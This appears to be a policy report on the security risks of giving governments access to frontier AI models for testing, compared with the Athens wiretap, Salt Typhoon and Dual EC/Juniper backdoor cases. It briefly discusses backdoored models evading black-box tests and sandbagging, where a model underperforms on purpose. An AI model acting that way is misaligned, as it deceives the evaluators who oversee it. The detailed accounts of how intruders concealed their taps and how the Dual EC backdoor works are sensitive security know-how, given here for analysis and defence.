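# Oversight Access as a Security Risk in Great-Power AI Competition

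## What outside testers see, and how that access can be misused

Governments have begun to test the most capable AI models, often before the public can use them. They want to know whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network or make a pathogen, and whether the developer's precautions work. The tests require some access to a system that the developer has good commercial reasons to keep closed, and that the developer's home country may regard as a strategic asset. A developer may not be able to give a government this access without making the model easier for others to seize, copy or spy on. This problem is hard even among allies, and harder between the United States and China, because each would be giving access to its main competitor.

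A developer has two main things to protect, its model weights and its safeguards. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, many billions of them in the largest models. Producing them requires very expensive computing, but they can be copied like any other file, and anyone who has the file can run the model without the developer's involvement. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. The refusals are trained into the weights, while the filters, called classifiers, are separate programs that scan a user's request or the model's answer and stop the dangerous ones. A thief who takes the weights can run the model without the classifiers and try to train the refusals away. Someone who learns only how the safeguards work has no copy of the model, but may be able to get dangerous answers out of the ordinary product.

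### From black-box to white-box

Researchers classify access by how much of a model's inner workings a tester can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguished black-box access, white-box access and "outside-the-box" access to documents and other background information. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) developed a finer scale and described the methods and risks associated with each level.

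Black-box access lets a tester send requests to a model and see only its outputs. Paying customers have a version of this, but they use the finished product, which has filters and a cap on requests. When the model fails to give a dangerous answer, they can't tell whether it lacks the ability or is refusing. Testers can get more access. On the scale that Charnock and colleagues use, black-box access can include the model's written-out reasoning (its chain of thought), a switch to turn the classifiers off, and a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse. With these, a tester can tell refusal from inability before release, while the developer can still hold the model back. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being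 audited.

Black-box testers cannot test everything. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular prompt once in 1,000 tries on average. The chance that a tester who asks $n$ times never sees it is $0.999^n$, which is about 37% after 1,000 tries and drops below 5% after roughly 3,000. Those figures are for a single prompt, but the number of possible prompts is practically endless, and the tester does not know which one to worry about. A backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off, can easily survive this kind of testing.

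Grey-box access adds some internal data. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then drawing one. Black-box testers see the draw. Grey-box testers can see the probabilities, usually as logarithms, and can add them up to get the chance of a whole answer made of tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots$:

$$\log P(\text{answer}) = \sum_i \log P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

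A tester who knows what wording to look for can now find the once-in-1,000 answer in a single pass. Grey-box testers may also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) to see whether a little extra training brings out an ability the safeguards had hidden. The result matters because a thief with the weights would try the same thing.

Sharing log-probabilities carries a risk for the developer because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a tester can use them to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture. The tester's notes become sensitive too, since they may contain the examples that undid the model's refusals or the prompts that got past a filter.

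White-box access lets a tester see all of a model's internals, including the activations (the numbers that pass through the model as it works) and the gradients (which show how a change in each weight would change the result), and examine the classifiers directly. The tester can also alter the model's internal state mid-task and watch what happens, which has exposed dangerous behaviours that testers working only with questions and answers had missed. White-box access also gives the tester a better chance of catching sandbagging, where a model underperforms in a test on purpose. These benefits are fairly well documented, but the evidence comes from models whose weights were already public, so testing them put no secrets at risk. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

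The losses could be large, because a tester with access to activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct some of the model's parameters, and in some circumstances perhaps the weights themselves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that, resource limits aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. However, a developer can give white-box access without handing over the weights file. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let testers work through an application programming interface (API) that accepts only certain kinds of request, or it can have the testers come to its offices.

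### Documents and staff

Some of what a government wants to know can't be learned from the model itself, such as what the company's own tests found or who can overrule its safety team. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors interview staff and see records of how the company trains its models, allocates computing power and makes decisions. One reason it gives is that a model can do harm inside the company that built it without ever going on sale, and tests of released products would miss that harm.

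Documents also help testers interpret their own results. The developer OpenAI once told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones, which is about the least a developer can disclose. Full internal reports would let a tester check the company's methods. The tester might notice, for example, that the company had run its tests only with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypassed them.

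Charnock and colleagues don't think one kind of access can replace another. A tester who has the entire training dataset but sees only the model's inputs and outputs would still find a backdoor very hard to detect. Leaked documents can be as damaging as leaked technical access. A competitor could copy the methods for selecting training data, and an attacker could immediately use a collection of prompts written to defeat the safeguards. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next.

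Outside testers also have limited time for this work. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, had about a week.

### The government testers

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to an announcement by its parent institute, NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). The Trump administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its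 budget at $10 million a year. The story also reports that the center has stopped publishing its research and that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about eight times that budget. The British government set it up after the first AI safety summit in 2023 to test what advanced models can do and how people might misuse them. Its access depends partly on the US government. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release but had dropped the request by October 2026, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

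On paper, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can legally seek very deep access to AI models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the EU's AI Act lets the office demand documents, and lets it evaluate a model directly if the documents don't suffice or an expert panel raises an alarm. Developers who refuse face fines. The European Commission's *Article 92* page states that for these evaluations the office can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission's draft rules of procedure also named model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

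The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and started by sending developers formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, works on the security of networks and software, so it has an interest in the vulnerabilities a model can find as well as in how dangerous the model is.

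### Testing a model and using it

Evaluation access is permission for an outsider to test a model to judge its abilities, risks or safeguards. Use access is permission to put a model to work, for example to find flaws in one's own software. For many abilities the difference is clear enough, because the test's output has no use outside the test. A tester who checks whether a model can draft contracts, for example, gets contracts that nobody needs.

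Tests of hacking ability are different because the tester runs the model on real software to see whether it can find unknown flaws. If it succeeds, the tester learns of a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, and can report it or keep it secret. Anyone who can test such a model can also use it to hack, and only the tester's intentions and the terms of the agreement separate testing from misuse.

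Press coverage easily blurs the difference between testing a model and using it. In September 2026 ENISA gained access to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. An EU spokesman said that the agency was "now testing it", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) says "tests" in its Dutch title but opens by reporting that the agency may "use" the model.

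The scale from black-box to white-box is little help here because it mostly ranks access by how much of the model a tester could copy. The helpful-only version falls under black-box access, the lowest level. Yet Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to help with a cyberattack. The evaluator would not need to see the model's weights to do this.

CAISI's arrangements show why this would worry a foreign government. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, evaluators from across government may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. There are sound reasons for all three, since refusals hide what a model can do and some of the relevant expertise and secrets are in classified programmes. But an official in Beijing or Brussels cannot tell from the outside whether the access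 is used only for testing.

### Three ways access goes wrong

A copied demand is a government's demand for access that cites or follows access already given to another government. In a hypothetical case, a developer lets its own government test a model before release. A second government, which controls a market the developer depends on, then makes the same test a condition of sale. The second government has stolen nothing and may be sincere, but the developer has lost its best argument for refusing, which was that it gives such access to no one.

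Access also creates new things to attack, such as an account, a server or a laptop at a testing institute. The attacker in this case is a third party, and the developer and the tester are both victims. For example, hackers who could never get into the developer's network might steal a password from a contractor at the institute and spend a weekend using the version of the model that does not refuse requests.

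An inspector could also be a spy. A team that visits a data centre to confirm that safeguards are in place could take the floor plan and the engineers' names back to its country's intelligence service.

These failures need different remedies. Better security on a tester's account may keep thieves out, but it won't stop a tester from misusing a valid password or give a second government a reason to drop its demand. The failures also leave different evidence. Copied demands tend to be public, but their cause is hard to establish because the second government might have asked anyway. When inspection is a cover for spying, the motive is rarely in doubt, but the proof may stay classified for decades.

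### The cost of keeping testers out

Refusing access is also risky. Outsiders with shallow access or none have to take a developer's word about systems that the developer itself may describe as dangerous. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains, and that companies "checking their own homework" has a poor record in other industries. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) similarly criticizes accepting the outputs of AI on "institutional faith". Developers can't solve the problem by publishing more, because many of the details that matter should stay confidential. A government that cannot examine models itself may first learn what one can do from an attack on its own networks.

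Current audits still require a good deal of trust in the company. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can likely manage the security risks with API access, accounts that expire, audit trails and non-disclosure agreements, and that grey-box access is feasible today. They also suggest that the benefits of access may outweigh its drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. This seems about right for a developer dealing with a testing firm in its own country, but it applies poorly to rival states. A company that volunteers can usually choose its tester, and a non-disclosure agreement works because a court can punish whoever breaks it, which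 no court will do to a foreign intelligence service.

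## Telephone wiretap mandates: Athens and Salt Typhoon

Governments made telephone companies build in access for the police long before anyone considered testing AI models. The industry uses the term "lawful intercept" for this equipment, which is hardware or software inside a communications network that lets the authorities tap chosen users. Intruders have got into it at least twice, in Greece in 2004 and in the United States two decades later. Each time, they took over or stole from a system that existed for legitimate investigators, and no rival state had asked for access.

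### What American law requires

The American mandate is the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which Congress passed in 1994 to preserve the police's ability to intercept calls as telephone technology changed. According to *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), an order from the federal telecoms regulator, the FCC, a carrier's equipment must be able to intercept a particular subscriber's communications, supply whatever information the carrier can reasonably get about who is calling whom, and deliver both to the government. It must do so unobtrusively, without exposing other people's calls or the investigation. Agencies can't dictate a particular design, and a carrier that follows a published industry standard complies. In 2005 the FCC extended the law to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect with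 the ordinary network.

CALEA's security clause, section 105, also requires carriers to ensure that an interception within their "switching premises" can be activated only with a court order or other lawful authority, and only with the intervention of one of the carrier's own employees. As written, the clause therefore prevents police from activating these interceptions themselves. The FCC must make rules requiring carriers to supervise their staff and keep secure records of every interception, authorised or not, as summarised in GAO's *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

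*The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, describes how a wiretap order gets from a court to a phone switch, using the AXE switches made by the Swedish company Ericsson as its example. An officer obtains a warrant and takes it to the phone company, where an employee fills in a form in a program called the interception management system (IMS). Separate software inside the switch, the remote-control equipment subsystem (RES), carries out the tap. When the target's phone makes a call, the RES copies the conversation into a second stream and sends it to a line that the police use. The IMS keeps a list of requested taps and the RES keeps a list of active ones, so an auditor who finds a tap on the RES list but not the IMS list has good reason to suspect that it is illegal.

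Wiretap laws shaped equipment that manufacturers then sold around the world. CALEA covers manufacturers as well as carriers, and 3GPP, the mobile industry's standards body, publishes lawful intercept specifications that any manufacturer can follow. Shipping one software release that includes the function is presumably cheaper than maintaining a version for each country's law. According to *A case of wiretapping gone awry*, a column in IT World Canada, Ericsson put wiretapping software in its switches to comply with legal requirements. Many countries besides the United States require taps, though, so CALEA alone doesn't explain why the function reached Greece.

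### Athens, 2004–05

In early 2003, technicians at Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile carrier, upgraded their Ericsson switches to a release that included the RES. Vodafone had not bought the IMS, which was optional. The switches could tap calls, but Vodafone's staff had no form for ordering a tap and no list of legitimate requests to compare with the active taps. Greece's decree on interception procedures did not take effect until March 2005, after the illegal tapping had ended.

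Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed what happened next from technical documents and hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee. In June 2004 someone opened accounts for five "shadow phones" to receive the copied calls, and nine more followed on 4 August. Over the next week the intruders planted their software in three of Vodafone's exchanges. They had loaded the numbers they wanted to tap by 11 August, two days before the opening ceremony of the Athens Olympics.

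The intruders used a maintenance feature. A telephone exchange has to run for years without a restart, so Ericsson lets engineers change its software while it is running. The software then consisted of about 1,760 blocks, each with a small spare area for corrections. To patch a block, an engineer replaces one instruction with a jump to new code in the spare area. The intruders patched 29 blocks this way. Their code called the RES directly, so when the prime minister made or received a call, the switch set up the same kind of connection as for a lawful wiretap and sent a copy of the call to a shadow phone. Automated text messages gave the listeners the caller's location.

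Mobile networks of this kind encrypt a call between the handset and the base station but not in the carrier's core network, which made the switches a good place to listen. End-to-end encryption would have closed that gap, but it would also have made lawful taps very difficult. That is why some governments want exceptional access, a way for them to read encrypted data.

Much of the intruders' work went into hiding the taps. Because they bypassed the IMS, the taps left no trace in its records, and they kept the tapped numbers in a part of the switch's memory hidden from the rest of the system. They altered the commands that list active software to leave out their own blocks. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that they also tampered with the command that prints checksums, the short codes technicians use to confirm that software is unchanged. The intruders also left themselves a way back in. If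 an administrator typed certain harmless commands followed by six spaces, the switch turned off both its transaction log and the alarm that should have reported this, and it accepted wiretap commands.

The intrusion came to light because a faulty software update that the intruders installed on 24 January 2005 stopped some text messages from getting through. The switch produced an automatic failure report, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson's engineers went through the switch's regular copies of its memory, found the hidden list of numbers and then the programs, and rebuilt the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code. They told Vodafone about the software on 4 March. Four days later Vodafone's chief executive ordered technicians to remove it, and on 10 March he told the government.

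The list had about 100 numbers, including those of the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, naval staff, peace activists and a Greek-American employee of the US embassy. Investigators never found any recordings, so nobody knows how many of the calls the intruders listened to.

Much of the evidence was soon lost. The exchange kept its transaction logs for only five days to leave space for billing data. In July 2005 Vodafone upgraded two servers and wiped their access logs, then destroyed the visitors' book for the relevant period under its usual retention policy. Prevelakis and Spinellis think that removing the software almost certainly warned the intruders and deprived the police of their chance to locate the shadow phones. Their timeline complicates this slightly, because it shows no further calls by the shadow phones from 4 March, the day Ericsson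 reported its findings. Greece's communications privacy authority later fined Vodafone €76 million.

Insiders were the first suspects. Vodafone's head of network planning, Costas Tsalikidis, had died in an apparent suicide the day before the government learned of the taps, but investigators never connected him to them. A Greek contractor, Intracom, had written much of Ericsson's switch software, so people in Greece had the necessary skills. Others suspected American intelligence, partly because the phones' locations matched property that the US embassy controlled. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for an American who had worked at the embassy.

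Investigators don't know how the intruders first got in, but it was not through the RES, which they could use only once they were able to rewrite the switch's software. People that skilled might have written their own code for copying calls, but they didn't need to, because Ericsson had already written it and Vodafone had installed it without the program meant to control it. An AI developer that builds a mode for turning off its classifiers for outside testers could make the same mistake if the mode exists on systems where no one records its use.

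### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government says China sponsors. The Wall Street Journal disclosed the group's campaign against American carriers in September 2024 and reported the next month that the targets included wiretap systems.

The official findings are fairly narrow. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records from several carriers, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics, and copied some of the information that American investigators had sought from the carriers under court orders. *Chinese spies infiltrated yet another U.S. telecom and accessed private conversations* (Tucker, 2024) reported that by the end of the year the White House had confirmed that a ninth American telecom company had been hacked.

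Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) listed AT&T, Verizon, Lumen and T-Mobile among about 80 victims in the United States and abroad, and cited earlier reports of some 150 high-value targets, including people close to Donald Trump. The Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025) went well beyond the official findings, describing hackers who could monitor virtually every phone call. According to officials cited by Fortune (2024), the hackers obtained the audio of calls and the content of texts from a much smaller group than the one whose call records they took.

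The best public evidence on the intercept systems comes from a senior FBI official's briefing to reporters in December 2024, reported by Nextgov. The hackers got into the systems that carriers maintain under CALEA, but the official said these were "not necessarily the initial entry vector" in all cases. Forensic analysis had shown that, at two of the victims, the hackers explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA system. The public record doesn't establish the order for the other carriers. The official also said the campaign had much broader aims than the wiretap systems.

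The attackers seem to have broken in by ordinary means. According to the FCC, they relied on publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses and did not need any undisclosed flaws. Nextgov reported that they exploited Cisco routers and that many of the breached systems lacked proper logging.

None of these findings describes hackers ordering their own taps, as the intruders did in Athens. But copying information about existing taps may be as useful to a foreign intelligence service. The CALEA systems handle orders under Title I of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers foreign powers and their agents, including Americans working for them. If Chinese intelligence obtained those orders, it could learn which of its agents the FBI had discovered and which it had not. The FBI official declined to say which foreign-intelligence systems the hackers had reached.

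It isn't clear that the Salt Typhoon hackers have left the telephone networks. In December 2025, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told reporters that he believed they were still inside and that agencies had given him conflicting assessments. An FBI cyber official still described the group as a broad threat in February 2026, according to CyberScoop (2026).

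### A security rule and its reversal

The FCC first responded by interpreting section 105 of CALEA more broadly. In January 2025, days before the change of administration, it ruled that the law already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception by anyone. It reasoned that carriers would be unlikely to meet that duty without basic measures such as changing default passwords, requiring two-factor authentication and fixing known flaws. Carriers had to apply these measures across the whole company, because an intruder could enter through an office computer or a supplier and move from there to the surveillance equipment. At the same time, the commission proposed requiring a wide range of communications companies to adopt security plans.

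The carriers' trade associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. Senator Maria Cantwell urged it not to, as Insurance Journal's *Senator Opposes FCC Plan to Reverse Cyber Rules Adopted After Salt Typhoon* (2025) reported. In November 2025 the commission, now under a Republican chairman, voted two to one to rescind the ruling. The majority's main legal argument was that section 105 covers only the interception of live calls within a carrier's switching premises, not stored data. The majority also held that the FCC could not enforce its reading of CALEA without first making formal rules, and that the ruling was too vague for carriers to know which weaknesses to fix. Carriers had meanwhile agreed to patch faster, review who could log in to which systems, and share more information about threats.

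The majority has a reasonable case on the wording, since the statute uses the phrase "within its switching premises". The reversal is harder to defend as security policy. In the two cases the FBI described, the hackers were elsewhere in the network before they reached the intercept system, and the January ruling was meant to close that route. The majority also argued that formal rulemaking was the proper process, but then withdrew the proposed rules as unnecessary. Commissioner Anna Gomez wrote in dissent that "handshake agreements without teeth will not stop state-sponsored hackers". She had offered to work on a bipartisan rule.

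In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the reversal was itself a rule. The FCC should therefore have sent it to Congress, which has a special procedure for overturning new rules. GAO decided only this procedural question, not which reading of CALEA is correct.

### The FBI's own system

A carrier sends the results of a wiretap to an agency, which also has to protect them. In March 2026 news organisations reported a break-in at the FBI. The basic facts are well established, because reporters saw the notices the government sent to Congress. According to Newsday, on 17 February the FBI began investigating abnormal log entries on an unclassified system that held, among other things, pen register results (records of the numbers a phone line has dialled) and personal information about people under investigation. Security Boulevard's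 *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* (2026) identified the system as the Digital Collection System Network.

Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026) gives the fullest account. The intruders got around the FBI's network security through the infrastructure of a vendor, a commercial internet provider. On 23 March senior Justice Department officials declared the breach a "major incident", a legal category for breaches that are likely to harm national security or that expose a significant amount of personal information. The notice did not specify which data the intruders might have taken.

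It also didn't name a culprit. TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) nevertheless called the breach "China-linked" in its opening sentence, while an expert quoted in IBTimes UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations* treated Salt Typhoon's involvement as unconfirmed. Chinese responsibility is plausible, but neither the notices nor later break-ins establish it. In November 2026 the FBI was investigating a breach of its national crime database, a different system, according to Xinhua's *FBI investigating cyberattack on crime database* (2026). In December IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that hackers linked to China had most likely entered systems used by the CIA and FBI, but that is not evidence about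 who entered the surveillance system in February.

### Were the mandates at fault?

Defenders of wiretap mandates can reply that the carriers' networks were badly secured throughout, and that hackers who got in through neglected routers would have stolen call records whether or not CALEA existed. The FBI's account supports this, at least for the two carriers where investigators worked out the sequence of events. The breadth of the theft also supports it, since any phone company keeps call records. There is therefore little public evidence that CALEA let Salt Typhoon in.

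A weaker criticism of the mandate still holds. An intercept system gives intruders who are already in a carrier's network something more valuable to steal, however they got in. CALEA did not create all of this risk, since police would still serve secret court orders on carriers without it. But it did require every carrier to maintain a working interception system, including carriers that could not keep intruders out of their routers. If poor security is common among carriers, that is a reason to worry about the mandate, because the government can't assume good security when deciding what carriers must install.

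The reply works less well for Athens, where Vodafone was running an interception function that it had no ordinary means of using. The function therefore gave the police no benefit to weigh against the risk. Buying the IMS and auditing the taps would have been sensible, as a defender could argue, but the intruders kept the numbers they tapped off the switch's official register, so comparing that register with the IMS's list might have shown nothing wrong. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest monitoring the switch from a separate computer with its own software, which an intruder in the switch could not alter.

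Section 105 requires carriers to prevent unauthorised activation of wiretaps. A commentator quoted in CPO Magazine after the FBI breach therefore also overstated the case by complaining that nobody had required carriers to secure the wiretap capability against adversaries. Since its reversal, the FCC no longer reads the section as covering the rest of the network. The section was never meant to protect the FBI's own computers, which come under a separate federal security law.

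The defenders also argue that investigators need taps. Congress accepted this in 1994, and the breaches haven't made it less true. That need justifies having some way to carry out a court order. It doesn't justify putting the function on switches whose owners lack the controls for it, or having the government require the access while leaving most of its protection to voluntary agreements. The FBI breach weakens the argument somewhat, because the agency with perhaps the strongest interest in keeping surveillance records secret could not keep intruders out of its own system.

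## Secret access to encryption: Dual EC, Juniper and Apple

A government that wants exceptional access to encrypted data can order a company to keep a copy of the keys, or it can secretly arrange for the encryption to be weaker than it looks. The US National Security Agency (NSA) appears to have taken the secret approach with Dual EC, a method for generating random numbers. Intruders later used one company's version of it for their own purposes.

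### How Dual EC works

Two computers that exchange encrypted messages need a secret key, which they make from random numbers. If an eavesdropper can predict those numbers, even a strong cipher won't protect the messages. Computers have only a little true randomness to draw on, as Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen explain in *Dual EC* (2015). They collect some from physical sources and use a fixed procedure, called a pseudorandom number generator, to turn it into many numbers. Anyone who learns the generator's internal state can run the same procedure and get every later number. Some of the output is public by design, such as the nonces (numbers used only once) that two computers exchange when they open a connection, so a good generator's output must reveal nothing about its state.

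The state of Dual EC is a very large number, $s$. The generator also uses two fixed points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve, which is the set of points $(x, y)$ that satisfy an equation of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. (The arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime.) A rule for adding two points gives a third point on the curve, and $sP$ means $s$ copies of $P$ added together. A computer can quickly calculate $sP$ from $s$ and $P$, but no practical way to recover $s$ from $P$ and $sP$ is publicly known.

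At each step the generator multiplies both points by $s$ and keeps only the $x$-coordinates:

$$\text{output} = x(sQ), \qquad \text{next state} = x(sP)$$

It removes 16 bits from the output before releasing it. Now suppose an eavesdropper knows a number $d$ for which $P = dQ$. From the output, the eavesdropper works out the point $sQ$ and multiplies it by $d$:

$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP$$

The $x$-coordinate of $sP$ is the generator's next state, so the eavesdropper can now predict all its later output. As an example with small numbers, let $P = 5Q$ and $s = 7$. The output reveals $7Q$, and multiplying that by 5 gives $35Q$, which equals $7P$.

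The missing 16 bits leave only 65,536 possibilities. About half of these match no point on the curve, and the eavesdropper can test the rest against the generator's next output. Shumow and Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, described this attack in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* (2007) and tried it with a $Q$ of their own. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

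No one has publicly shown how an outsider could calculate $d$ from $P$ and $Q$. But whoever creates $Q$ can pick $d$ first and compute $Q$ from it. The NSA calls this kind of access NOBUS, short for "nobody but us".

### The warning and the withdrawal

NIST, the US standards institute, published Dual EC as a standard in 2006. The standard specified $P$ and $Q$ but didn't explain where $Q$ came from. Shumow and Ferguson said they didn't know whether the designer had the number linking $P$ and $Q$, and they were careful not to accuse NIST of planting a back door. They suggested removing many more bits from the output or generating a new random $Q$ for each use.

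Emails made public in 2014 show that John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, had asked about $Q$ three years before their talk. A colleague on the project replied that $Q$ was "in essence" the public half of a key pair with a random private half. He added that $Q$ could have been generated by an open procedure, but that the NSA had rejected this and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. According to Kelsey, the NSA later said it had generated the points in a "secure, classified way". NIST kept the algorithm after the 2007 warning, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers.

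Dual EC came into use even though most cryptographers had assumed that nobody would choose it, since it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives and its output was measurably biased. In September 2013 The New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported on documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. According to the Times, classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. That December Reuters reported that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in one of its software libraries. NIST withdrew its recommendation of the algorithm, dropped it from *Draft Special Publication 800-90A Revision 1* (2014), and published the final version in 2015.

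The NSA has not published $d$ or admitted to having it, so the case against the agency is circumstantial. The case is still strong, because an agency with no interest in $d$ would have had little reason to refuse a $Q$ generated by an open procedure.

### Juniper's firewalls

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, added Dual EC to its NetScreen firewalls in October 2008. Companies and government agencies used these firewalls to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between offices or between an office and its remote staff. Juniper used its own $Q$. In 2013 it said that this protected its customers, and that a second generator also protected them by scrambling Dual EC's output before anyone outside could see it.

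*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) tested those claims by reverse-engineering dozens of versions of the firewall's software, and found that the second generator never ran in the default configuration. It sat inside a loop that was supposed to continue until a counter passed 31, but the routine that called Dual EC had already set the same counter to 32, so Dual EC's raw output went straight to the rest of the system. An accredited laboratory had certified the software without noticing this.

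The 2008 release had also lengthened the firewall's nonces from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes of output to recover the generator's state, so the old nonces would have been too short. Another change made the device generate nonces in advance, usually before the private keys for the same connections. An eavesdropper who knew $d$ could therefore take the nonce from a single recorded connection, recover the state, run the generator forward to get the private key, and decrypt the traffic. Some older configurations resisted this attack if the two ends shared a strong password. Checkoway and colleagues bought a firewall, installed a $Q$ whose $d$ they knew, and decrypted test connections set up in three ways.

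In 2012 someone broke into Juniper's network and replaced its $Q$ with another. The intruder changed only the $x$-coordinate and the expected answer for the built-in self-test. Juniper then shipped the altered software to its customers as an official release. Nobody could have detected the change by testing the firewall's output, because the numbers looked just as random as before to anyone without the new $d$. Juniper announced on 17 December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code. It first put its own $Q$ back, and agreed to remove Dual EC only after press coverage of the researchers' findings.

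### What is still unknown

Juniper has never explained how it generated its original $Q$, so it isn't clear whether anyone could read the traffic between 2008 and 2012. If nobody kept the linking number, nobody could have used the weakness until the intruders replaced $Q$ with their own.

Juniper has said it added Dual EC for a customer it would not name. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) identified the customer as the US Defense Department, the NSA's parent agency. A former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees told Bloomberg that the department had made the algorithm a condition of some future contracts, and that Juniper's engineers already knew about the suspected back door. Members of Congress asked the NSA in 2021 whether it had requested that Juniper add Dual EC, according to the Office of Rep. Stephen F. Lynch's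 *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks*. They also asked for a "lessons learned" report on Dual EC that NSA officials had mentioned in 2018. A Senate aide told Bloomberg that the agency had said it couldn't find the report.

Bloomberg attributed the intrusion to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence. The attribution is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Juniper Networks (2020) blamed only a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit". No victims other than Juniper were publicly known by 2021, so there is no public proof that the intruders read anyone's traffic.

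Juniper's letter also says that Dual EC neither caused nor aided the intrusion. That may well be true of the break-in, but once the intruders could edit the code, Dual EC let them decrypt traffic by changing a number. Checkoway and colleagues argue that adding this capability to a program without one generally takes far more invasive changes, which are more likely to be spotted. The same incident gives some reason to doubt that larger changes would be spotted, because intruders also planted a master password in the firewall software. According to the researchers, it was there by April 2013, and it too went unnoticed until 2015. But using the password meant logging in to a device, which left a small record unless the hacker deleted it, while an eavesdropper who knew $d$ could decrypt intercepted traffic without logging in.

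### "Keys Under Doormats" and the GCHQ reply

Five months before Juniper's announcement, *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) argued that exceptional access would create openings for people other than the police. The paper, by 15 computer scientists and security experts, responded to officials who wanted companies to redesign their products so that investigators with a court order could read encrypted data.

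One of their objections is that guaranteed access would expose old messages. Many systems now delete each key soon after using it, so that a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's traffic. A company that must be able to decrypt that traffic for the police has to keep the keys somewhere, and that store becomes an obvious target. Another objection is that the added complexity would produce flaws nobody would foresee, because so many products would have to work with the access system. A messaging company with users in many countries would also have to decide which governments' orders to obey, and a government that won access for its own police would find it hard to explain why another should not have the same.

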